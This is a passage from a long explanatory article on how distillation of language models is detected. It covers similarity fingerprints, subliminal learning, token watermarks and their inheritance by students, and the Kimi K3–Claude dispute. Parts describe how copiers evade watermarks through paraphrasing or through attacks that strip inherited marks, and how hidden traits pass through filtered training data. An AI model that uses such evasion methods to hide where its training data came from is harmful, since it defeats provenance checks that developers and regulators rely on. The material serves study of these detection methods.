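The teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and the students were versions of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. For each of nine datasets on programming, mathematics, science and riddles, Li and colleagues trained one student on R1's answers and another without them. The method had to identify the distilled student in each pair. It identified the correct student in eight of the nine pairs when it used a stand-in only for the teacher, and in all nine when it used stand-ins for the students too. The researchers report the first result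 as 94% because they averaged the accuracy across four subject areas, three of which had perfect scores.

Guessing would get all nine right only once in 512 tries, so the method detects something, but it is less clear that it detects routing habits passed on by R1. The stand-ins learn only from text, so their routing can't contain information that isn't in the 280 answers. A classifier that looked for stylistic habits directly in the answers got seven of the nine pairs right, so on this evidence the routing adds little.

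Each test also included exactly one distilled student, which made the task much easier than judging a single suspect. All the distilled students were trained from R1, so we can't tell whether the method recognises R1 in particular or any model that writes out long reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that routing is harder to disguise than what a model says about its own identity, which a copier can change with a prompt. That is plausible when the investigator can see the student's internals, but the black-box version relies on the student's text, which a prompt can also change.

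### Students that have had further training

Most of these experiments test students straight after distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 public models that various groups had made by training two of DeepSeek-R1's students further. For ten of the models, the further training included no new answers from R1.

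Their method, SCOUT, returns to Wadhwa and colleagues' idea of grammatical patterns, using runs of three to five words. It ignores the patterns that all the candidates use about equally often. It also corrects for candidates whose writing is close to everyone's:

Z = (student's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / σ,

where σ measures how much the other candidates' distances vary. Suppose a student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.32 from B, while the other candidates average 0.31 from A and 0.40 from B. If σ is 0.04 for both, Z is −0.25 for A and −2 for B. SCOUT picks B, because the student is unusually close to it.

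The table shows how many of the 12 models each method traced to R1, out of ten candidates.

| Method | Mathematics prompts, two sets | Conversation prompts, two sets |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' patterns | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Rawat and colleagues, earlier version from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, earlier version from after distillation | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

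SCOUT also correctly found no trace of R1 in the two models the students had started from. As the last row shows, if an investigator chooses an earlier version that already behaves like R1, the comparison hides the resemblance.

In a separate test, Jang and colleagues let SCOUT answer "none of these". It identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 out of 19 trained on conversations. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, it named no other model. This is the best result so far for distillation from text, but with no errors in 19 cases, the true rate of naming a wrong model when the teacher is absent could still be around 15%. They also found that enough further training on other data can make a teacher impossible to identify, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation. They have not tested SCOUT against copiers who try to evade it,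 for example by rewriting the teacher's answers before training on them.

### Subliminal learning

All these methods look for habits that a student could have learned from the content of the teacher's text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait that the text doesn't mention, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it only to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before training.

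Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and the student shared a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights. This is probably because the same weights affect both the numbers a model produces and its favourite animal. When a student that starts from the teacher's weights learns to produce the teacher's numbers, it also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may be unrelated to a preference for cats.

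The effect is fragile even when teacher and student share a base model. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and not with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one, compared with 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues' results may not apply to those models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

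Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to help the owner of a closed model. A rival without the owner's weights has to start from a different base, and a hidden trait would probably not transfer to it. Visible habits do transfer between bases. The students in Rawat and colleagues' experiments had several bases, and *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that a text classifier attributed two students of a GPT model to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. But a model can also pick up visible habits in other ways.

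### Sibling teachers and public text

Suppose a company owns a closed model and also publishes a smaller one with a similar style. A developer trains a student on the published model's answers, as its licence allows, and the company tests the student against the closed model. DistillTrace would probably report distillation. It measures only whether the suspect's answers suit the teacher better than the reference models' answers do, and those of the published model's student could easily do so. In the earlier example, the reference models' replies averaged 0.7 and those of the closed model's own student averaged 1.2. If the published model's student averaged 1.1, it would also be well above the reference models.

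Huang, Shi, Li and their respective colleagues did not test such a student. Jang and colleagues report that adding close relatives of the teacher to SCOUT's candidates sharply reduced how often it picked the right teacher. An investigator should still include these relatives, because leaving them out only hides the uncertainty. The evidence may then show only that the student learned from some member of the family.

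Models from different companies can also be related in this way. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the top candidates for its teacher were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. This could mean that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on the Chinese models' answers. GPT-OSS and R1 might also resemble each other because both learned from OpenAI's earlier model o1, which was among the top candidates when the researchers tested R1. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary. They had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used the far older GPT-2 XL.

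A more basic problem is that a student's behaviour cannot show how its developer obtained the teacher's answers if those answers are also public. Suppose two developers train the same base model in the same way on the same 1,000 answers from a teacher. One paid to query the teacher, against its terms of service, and the other downloaded the answers from a public website. The resulting students would be identical.

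A more common case is a model trained on a large collection of web pages, some of which contain the teacher's answers. Its score would depend on how many of those answers it saw and what training came afterwards. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a small share would leave little trace, but Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after training a student on 32 of its answers and nothing else. None of these studies used a typical web-trained model as a control, so it is unknown where one would fall between these extremes.

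*Who's Behind the Text?* shows why such controls are needed. Its classifier attributed most of the text from each of four widely used models to a single model family, about as consistently as it did for known students. None of the four has a reported teacher. Their makers may have distilled them, or the models may have learned the style from public text.

To find out how a developer got the answers, an investigator needs other evidence, such as records of who queried the teacher. Rawat and colleagues note that AI companies mainly rely on such records to detect distillation, for example by linking accounts through their internet addresses. In a dispute like the one over Kimi K3, the teacher's owner may be the only party that has these records.

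## Marks planted in a teacher's outputs

A teacher's owner can add a secret signal to the model's answers instead of relying on natural resemblance. If a student learns the signal during training, the owner can test for it as evidence of copying, because an independent model would be unlikely to contain it. The signal has to be strong enough for a student to learn without spoiling the answers for ordinary customers.

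### A watermark in the choice of tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model chooses a token, a hash of the preceding tokens and a secret key determines how the vocabulary is split into a "green list" and a "red list". The model then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token.

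Suppose "big" and "large" are the only plausible next words, equally likely, and only "large" is green. With δ = 2, "large" becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "big", so its probability rises from 50% to 88%. The lists change with the preceding word, so "big" might be green elsewhere. Both words fit, so a reader sees nothing odd.

Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens written without the key should contain about γT of them. For a text with G green tokens, the test statistic is

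z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.5 and T = 400, we expect 200 green tokens, and the denominator is 10. A text with 245 green tokens has z = 4.5, and an unmarked text would score at least that high about three times in a million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. The mark is harder to detect in predictable text, where the model has few plausible tokens to choose between.

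Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, also depends on a key and the preceding tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes how SynthID-Text draws many candidate tokens and makes them compete in pairs over several rounds. In each round, the key gives every candidate a 0 or a 1, and a 1 beats a 0. The winners therefore have more 1s than the half expected by chance. Anthropic uses a version of this scheme in Claude.

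### Radioactivity

These watermarks were designed to identify text written by AI. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that they also leave a trace in models trained on that text. For example, if the watermark makes the teacher prefer "large" to "big" after certain words, a student that imitates the teacher's answers learns the same preference.

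The trace is much fainter than the original mark, so the owner needs far more text to detect it. If 51% of a student's tokens are green instead of 50%, a 400-token answer has z = 0.4, which could easily occur by chance. With 100,000 tokens, z is 6.3 and the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰.

Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with and without a watermark. They then fine-tuned a first-generation Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked pairs. The amount of watermarked data needed to detect the copying depended on what the teacher model's owner could see.

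| What the owner has | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights and the answers it trained on | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The student's text and the answers it trained on | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The student's weights only | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| The student's text only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

If the teacher's owner has the student's weights, they can feed marked text through the student and check which token it predicts at each position. With only the student's text output, the test took roughly 10,000 queries. Further fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the trace without removing it, raising one p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

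The test can also flag an innocent model, one that never trained on marked text. To bring out the trace, the owner uses prompts that contain marked text, and an innocent model may repeat phrases from them that are full of green tokens. With such prompts, innocent models got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Sander and colleagues fixed this by ignoring any sequence that appears in the prompt and counting every other sequence only once. The average then rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of innocent models.

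The watermark is much harder to detect in a student when it uses more preceding tokens. In another experiment, with all the training text marked, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences are more varied, so each one appears less often in the training text and the student learns less about which token should follow it.

Pan, Liu and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that SynthID-Text fades even faster. When the watermark depended on two preceding tokens, they could not detect it in a million tokens of a student's text. Desyatirikov's reference version uses four. Anthropic has not disclosed how many Claude's watermark uses, so outsiders can't tell whether a student would inherit it. This also makes it hard to assess the official claim that watermarks were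 found in Chinese models.

### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

An ordinary watermark boosts all green tokens equally, whether or not a student is likely to learn from them. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) instead choose tokens for their expected effect on the student. The owner doesn't know which model a copier will train, so a small proxy model stands in for the student.

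Ideally, the owner would calculate how much training the proxy on each possible token would increase its later preference for green ones. That is too slow to do for a whole vocabulary at every step, so the researchers derive an approximation that needs only the proxy's probabilities:

Δₜ = qₜ(gₜ − L).

Here qₜ is the proxy's probability for token t, gₜ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. The teacher adds λΔₜ to the token's score, where λ sets the strength of the mark.

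The table shows the effect on two invented choices, assuming that the teacher and the proxy agree and that only two tokens are possible. The real teacher was about equally accurate at the two strengths used, δ = 6 and λ = 140.

| Choice | Green token's probability, unmarked | Ordinary watermark | Antidistillation fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" (green) or "thus" (red) | 50% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
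| "5" (green, wrong) or "4" (red, right) in a sum | 0.1% | 29% | 0.13% |

Both methods mark the text where the choice of words is free. The ordinary watermark also often corrupts the sum, but the new method barely affects it because Δ is tiny when the proxy is nearly certain.

To test a suspect, the owner measures its average probability g of choosing a green token in n different contexts. The p-value is at most

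exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

With γ = 0.5, g = 0.52 and n = 10,000, this is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The true probability of such a result by chance is usually lower than the formula gives.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), conversations (OASST1) and short programming tasks (MBPP). Each student was either the same Qwen model as the proxy or a Llama model. When the owner didn't have the student's exact training data, the new method gave a better trade-off between detection and quality on all three datasets. On GSM8K, for example, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. When the owner did have the training data, the two methods did about equally well on MBPP.

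In the hardest test, the owner could only query the Llama student, used a Qwen model as a proxy, and had no access to the training data. The test included 100 students trained on marked GSM8K answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. At a threshold that flagged no unmarked students, the new method detected 55% of the marked students, while the ordinary watermark detected 24%. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one unfamiliar architecture, and 100 unmarked students are too few to rule out a false accusation rate of up to about 3%.

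Marking also makes the teacher's answers much worse. The teacher solved 67% of the problems with the new mark at this strength and 66% with the ordinary watermark. Weaker settings of both left its accuracy at around 80%, and the strongest reduced it to around 40%. Few customers would accept such a loss, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking answers only when a stream of requests looks like an attempt to copy the model. A copier's training data would then mix marked and unmarked answers. In the researchers' tests, detection weakened as the marked share fell, and with a small enough share neither method worked well.

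### Rewriting the answers before training

A token watermark depends on exact wording, so a copier can weaken it by paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training on them. Pan and colleagues tried this with 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. For the strongest mark, paraphrasing raised the p-value on 3,000 tokens of student output from about 10⁻⁸¹ to about 10⁻⁵, which is still suspicious. Several weaker marks disappeared completely.

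Paraphrasing also damaged the training data. On a test of open-ended conversation, the students' scores fell by 15–32%, and some lost most of what they had gained from the teacher. This damage is a deterrent, although a better paraphrasing model would probably do less harm. Pan and colleagues also tested attacks on the watermark itself. These removed all the inherited marks, and one had little effect on the students' abilities.

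A copier may weaken the marks without trying to. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers with different watermarking schemes, both marks became harder to detect. Using more teachers with the same total amount of data weakened the marks further, but the student performed about as well as before.

### Marking how a model converses

In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) planted a habit instead of a preference for certain tokens. They gave a Llama teacher a hidden instruction to end its answers with a question about what the user was trying to do. When prompted for 3 + 3, one student trained on such answers gave 6, followed by a question about what the calculation was for.

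The researchers trained 63 students from three small base models. Some learned from answers that nearly all ended in a question, and others from data in which about a fifth of the answers were marked. A third group learned from data with a less obvious planted habit, in which about a fifth of the answers added advice such as "In practice, this works best when…". The control students learned from the same teacher without any planted habit. The remaining students learned from answers to paraphrased prompts.

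Another language model then judged 561 answers from each student. Three people checked 200 of its judgements, and the majority confirmed 94% of the questions and 86% of the advice it had identified. The table shows how often each habit appeared.

| Model | Question, nearly all answers marked | Question, a fifth marked | Advice, a fifth marked | Controls: question / advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.9% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 0.2% / 1.2% |
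| Gemma students | 80.9% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 0% / 1.5% |
| OLMo students | 73.6% | 32.0% | 6.7% | 0.7% / 1.5% |
| Qwen students | 41.1% | 16.0% | 7.4% | 1.7% / 1.8% |

All three families learned both habits, but to very different degrees. In the first column, the students' rates are 89%, 81% and 45% of the teacher's. When only a fifth of the answers were marked, the OLMo students asked questions more often than their teacher, and Yang and colleagues don't know why.

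Twenty lab members and invited guests rated conversations with and without the planted habits. Average satisfaction differed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of quality.

A habit might survive paraphrasing better than a token watermark, since a reworded question is still a question. The experiments don't establish this, because the researchers paraphrased the users' prompts and not the teacher's answers. Paraphrasing the prompts alone reduced the teacher's own rate of asking questions from 91% to 60%. The researchers acknowledge that a copier who noticed the questions could filter them out, but expect the advice to be harder to remove.

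The controls are reassuring about students of this teacher, but many chatbots end their answers with a question without having learned it from a marked model. An owner would have to measure how common the habit is among independent chatbots, which again raises the problem of choosing fair controls.

### Signals tied to neurons

Independent researchers described another approach in a 2026 blog post. They chose certain neurons in a Qwen teacher and assigned each one a secret pattern of tokens that became more or less likely whenever the neuron was active. They then compared how closely a student matched the true patterns with how closely it matched 1,000 random ones.

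The test detected a student trained on the teacher's probabilities. For a student trained only on the teacher's text, the p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after correcting for the unmarked teacher's natural preferences. Neither value was low enough to meet the researchers' threshold. These results are preliminary and come from one pair of models. The weaker, text-only result matters more for commercial services that reveal only text.

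### What a secret key adds

A test with a randomly chosen key needs no control models, unlike the tests of natural resemblance, because the owner can calculate how likely a match is by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a model that did not copy the teacher should choose green tokens about half the time, even if both were trained on the same web pages. Its makers could not have favoured green tokens without the key or text generated using the key.

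This calculation is valid only if the owner chose the key before examining the suspect. Someone who tried 10,000 random keys on an innocent model would expect one of them to give a p-value of about 0.0001. The owner could show that the key was chosen beforehand by publishing a dated cryptographic commitment to it, like the ones used in disputes over image classifiers. A judge might need to run the test privately, since revealing the key would help copiers remove the mark.

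A very low p-value would then be strong evidence that marked text had influenced the student. As with natural resemblance, it would not show whether the developer had queried the teacher or found its answers online.

Detecting a watermark is much harder without its key, as Desyatirikov's audit of Claude shows. In the audit, Claude had to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should make the choice change with the number. Ten versions of a published test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

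In a redesigned test, the share of Fable's answers that named its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's last digit. The share varied by 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 points for Sonnet 5, two Claude models that were not yet marked. But it varied by 59 points for an unmarked Qwen model in a similar test, so the variation alone could not prove that Fable had a watermark. The planned test was also inconclusive, because Fable had refused to answer for some numbers more often than others.

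The best evidence came from Sonnet 5, where the variation rose from 12 to 47 points after Anthropic added its watermark, in a pattern much like Fable's. Anthropic also watermarked Haiku 4.5, but it showed no clear change. With the watermark's key, Anthropic could test the text directly instead of inferring a watermark from such patterns.

### Answers collected before marking began

A key is no help with answers that were never marked. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from the start, and the company is adding it to older ones. Desyatirikov found that Anthropic's list of marked models omitted Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 on 23 September but included both by 8 November.

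When a copier collected the answers therefore matters as much as which model produced them. A student trained on Sonnet 5's answers from July 2026 would not have inherited the watermark from them, but one trained on its answers from mid-November might have. A negative watermark test on the first student is no evidence against copying, so the owner has to rely on natural resemblance or records of who queried the model.

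## The dispute over Kimi K3 and Claude

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the language model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, US officials accused the company of distilling K3 from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The public evidence consists of Anthropic's records of who queried Claude, K3's responses about its identity, and K3's writing style.

### The accusations and the replies

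According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 scored within three points of Fable 5 at a much lower cost per task.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first accusation, but didn't name Moonshot. The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* reports his claim that officials were finding "watermarks" of US language models on many Chinese ones. MeriTalk dates the interview to 21 July and says he threatened sanctions.

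The next day, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, directly accused Moonshot of targeting Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Bessent then wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert distillation that crosses into theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Adding a company to the Entity List effectively cuts off its access to US technology unless the government grants a licence.

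The White House had been working on foreign distillation of US models for months. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a memorandum on the subject that Kratsios signed in April, a day after a House committee advanced a bill to authorise sanctions.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some AI experts called the July accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected that officials had not justified the claim and that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. Others pointed to K3's technical innovations, which copying Claude's answers would not explain. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), says that the accusations lack any evidence and apply a double standard, because many US companies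 have distilled Chinese models. The ministry didn't name those companies or offer evidence of its own.

The copyright objection is relevant to what a technical test could prove. Distillation is common and often legitimate, and Anthropic's complaint is that its rivals broke its terms of service and its restrictions on access from China. Even proof that K3 had learned from Claude's answers would not show how Moonshot got them.

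Bessent's claim about watermarks is hard to evaluate because he didn't say which models or tests he meant. If he meant a signal planted in Claude's choice of words, the dates are a problem, because Anthropic promises such marks from launch only for models released on or after 2 August, after both K3's release and his interview. He could have meant another company's models, since Google's Gemini chatbots also carry a watermark. He may also have used "watermark" loosely, for signs such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude.

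### Fifteen days

Moonshot's side disputed Kratsios's version by pointing to the short time between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically on X that the company must have trained a new frontier model in just 15 days. He dated K3's launch to 15 July, a day earlier than other sources do. The Ministry of Commerce also mentioned the short interval.

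The timing is a good argument against the idea that most of K3's strength comes from Fable. Training a very large model from random weights takes far longer than two weeks, so most of the work must have come before Fable's public release. Moonshot could not have used Fable's answers during that work unless it had earlier access to Fable.

The argument doesn't rule out a smaller role for Fable. Developers usually fine-tune a model at the end of its training, and fine-tuning on another model's answers can take only days. Moonshot would have had to collect the answers quickly, but Anthropic says another Chinese developer, MiniMax, did something similar. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude when a new Claude model was released, and it redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

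A late addition of this kind could change how a model writes without adding much to its abilities. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after training a student on only 32 of the teacher's answers, too few to produce a frontier model. A trace of Claude in K3 would therefore be weak evidence that Claude explains K3's performance.

The 15 days are also irrelevant to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have queried for months. Anthropic had accused it of doing that in February.

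### What Anthropic's traffic records show

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) appeared on 23 February, almost five months before K3. It accuses three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers through accounts it calls fraudulent. The numbers of exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, were very different:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
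| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to these companies using IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. For Moonshot, the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also says that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

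If Anthropic's account is accurate, people at Moonshot collected far more text than a student model needs to pick up a teacher model's behaviour. Sander and colleagues, for example, used 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

But the records don't show what happened to the answers after they left Anthropic's servers. Moonshot could have trained a model on them, used them to evaluate its own models, or thrown most of them away. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic, which has published a summary but not the underlying records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in the same post it argues that distillation strengthens the case for US export controls on chips. That doesn't make its account false, but an independent check would be very useful.

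The post also mentions "behavioral fingerprinting", its term for systems that look for patterns in the requests customers send, such as huge numbers of similar prompts about one narrow skill. These systems compare the behaviour of accounts, whereas the model fingerprints in earlier sections compare the behaviour of two models. A match would mean that someone is probably collecting training data, but it would give Anthropic no information about any finished model.

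Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved Claude's Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a distillation case, so somebody apparently tried to distil one of Anthropic's strongest models during that period. This alone doesn't connect Claude's answers to K3, and any answers collected after 16 July would have come too late to be used in it.

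### K3 calls itself Claude

Soon after K3's release, users reported that it sometimes introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study from the research training programme MATS, tested this on 17 July by asking K3 who it was, with no other instructions. K3 said it was Claude in four of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could have been from about 17% to 69%.

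Three days later, K3 answered "Kimi" ten times out of ten and never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers across four versions of the test. The study suggests that Moonshot had changed something in its service. A developer can evidently remove this sign within days, so we could conclude very little from its absence in another model.

The study also describes an experiment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who included other models as controls. The Qwen and GPT models never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each, while K3 did. K3's claims depended heavily on how the question was worded, though, and most came from one version of it.

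When Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's answer, K3 sometimes completed it with a technical identifier such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models never describe themselves this way, so K3 can't have learned the habit by imitating how Claude introduces itself. Programmers use these identifiers to tell a service which model they want, so K3 may have seen them in public code or in its developer's records of queries. The identifier refers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, so it doesn't point to Fable.

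Many models get their own name wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a survey of 102 models, of which 36 named a different language model in response to at least one prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. Few people would conclude from these replies that Anthropic had distilled DeepSeek's model.

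*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows that a copier who deletes the name "Claude" from the training data may still produce a model that calls itself Claude. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and removed every answer that named a model or a company. Open models fine-tuned on the remaining answers often began to call themselves GPT or Claude anyway. A model apparently associates a way of writing with the name that appeared alongside it elsewhere.

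This result makes distillation a more plausible cause of K3's behaviour, since filtering by Moonshot might not have prevented it. But it also suggests that anything that makes a model write like Claude could make it use Claude's name. If so, the name and the style are not fully independent evidence.

### Texts that read like Claude's

The best evidence about K3's style came out four months after its release. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies each write 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces, which produced 2,542 texts after a few refusals. Five models then acted as detectors. Each read one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and guessed which model had written it.

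Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the other two detectors, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text. The top three detectors identified the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts by the other eight companies' models, they were right only 35%, 20% and 12% of the time.

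All three attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude. They did the same with GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, which Anthropic has also accused of distillation. The table shows how often they correctly attributed texts by four Kimi models to Moonshot.

| Model | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 57% | 3% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% | 51% | 17% |
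| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At least part of the fall from 77% to 0% in Fable 5.2's column has an explanation other than copying. Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff is June 2026. It could have learned how K2.5 and K2.6 write from texts labelled with their names, but its training data contained no texts labelled as K3's. Similarly, Fable 5.2 recognised 89% of the texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, from April, but only 1% of those by Qwen3.8 27B, from August.

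We should therefore expect a detector to miss Moonshot as the author of K3's texts, but that does not explain why it attributed them to Anthropic.

One possible reason is that a detector names a familiar company when it doesn't recognise the author. Desai and colleagues found that this happens often. When Fable 5.2 named Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time, because it also credited Anthropic or OpenAI with most of the texts by xAI and MiniMax, about half of Zhipu's and over a third of Moonshot's.

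To find out whether K3 was another such case, the researchers looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most open models mistaken for Claude, the detectors mentioned few of the traits that set Claude's writing apart. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, and all three detectors mentioned the same dry wit in these two models' texts as in Claude's. Opus 5.5 also mentioned endings that return to the opening and articles that close on a quotation, and Argon mentioned spaces around dashes and asides in brackets.

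A detector might attribute a text to Claude first and then report Claude's traits to justify that answer. Kimi K2's texts help check for this. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of them to Claude, almost as many as K3's, but found far fewer of Claude's traits in them. If the detectors were only making up traits to justify their answers, they should have reported as many for K2 as for K3.

Desai and colleagues also ran a stylometric analysis, which measures features of writing statistically. It showed the same shifts, even after they removed the information-dense style that many recent models share. This is probably the strongest part of the evidence, because it doesn't depend on which company a detector picks when its confidence is low.

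Google's model agreed with Anthropic's two, which is also reassuring because Anthropic is a party to the dispute. The news articles were based on stories from October 2026, about three months after K3 had stopped using Claude's name in the MATS tests. K3 was still writing like Claude then, so style seems much harder to remove than a name.

Other results are less consistent with this account. The MATS study compared K3's short answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in situations that encouraged lying.

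| Feature, share of answers | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| The word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

On two of these three features, K3 was much closer to GPT-5.2. Telling K3 that it was Claude barely changed its style, and it accepted the name only five times out of ten. Greenblatt likewise found that K3's statements about its values were much like Claude's, but that its hidden reasoning was more like that of OpenAI's models.

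The two studies may not conflict, because one used short replies and the other used whole stories and articles, and Claude itself may write differently in each. Sonnet 4.6 was only one of four Claude models in Desai and colleagues' study, so K3 might resemble the others more. The MATS researchers chose their features by hand and call their analysis exploratory. But an accuser who looked only at long texts, or a defender who looked only at short ones, could make the case look much clearer than it is.

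### Does distillation reliably leave a style behind?

Desai and colleagues describe their results as consistent with public reports of distillation. Besides K3 and GLM-5.3, they point to models whose texts the detectors mostly attributed to GPT. One is Grok 4.7 from xAI, whose head, Elon Musk, has testified that the company "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Others are from Alibaba and MiniMax, which distilled GPT-5 according to an advisory from the US National Security Agency and other bodies.

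Musk's testimony is the most useful of these reports because it comes from the developer rather than an accuser. The others would fit several different results. Anthropic says MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, and it has also accused Alibaba. Yet the detectors found little or no trace of Claude in the newest models from MiniMax and Alibaba. If those models had read like Claude, that would also have fit the public reports.

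MiniMax may have used Claude's answers for an earlier model, or later training on GPT's answers may have hidden Claude's influence. Both MiniMax and Moonshot also mainly asked Claude about coding and tool use, which may not teach a student model how to write a story. But that would not explain why K3's stories do read like Claude's.

The name a model gives and the style it writes in can also point to different developers. Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi", according to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, yet Fable 5.2 recognised 93% of K2.5's texts as Moonshot's.

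### Other ways to end up writing like Claude

Suppose that K3 really does write like Claude and that this isn't a coincidence. It could have happened without any distillation of Fable.

**Moonshot may have used older Claude models.** This fits Anthropic's February accusation and the identifier for Opus 4.5, and it avoids the 15-day problem. However, K2.6 came out two months after that accusation and still read like a Kimi model to Fable 5.2. Moonshot might have saved Claude's answers for K3 or collected more later. If it used older models, Moonshot did distil Claude, but Kratsios named the wrong Claude model.

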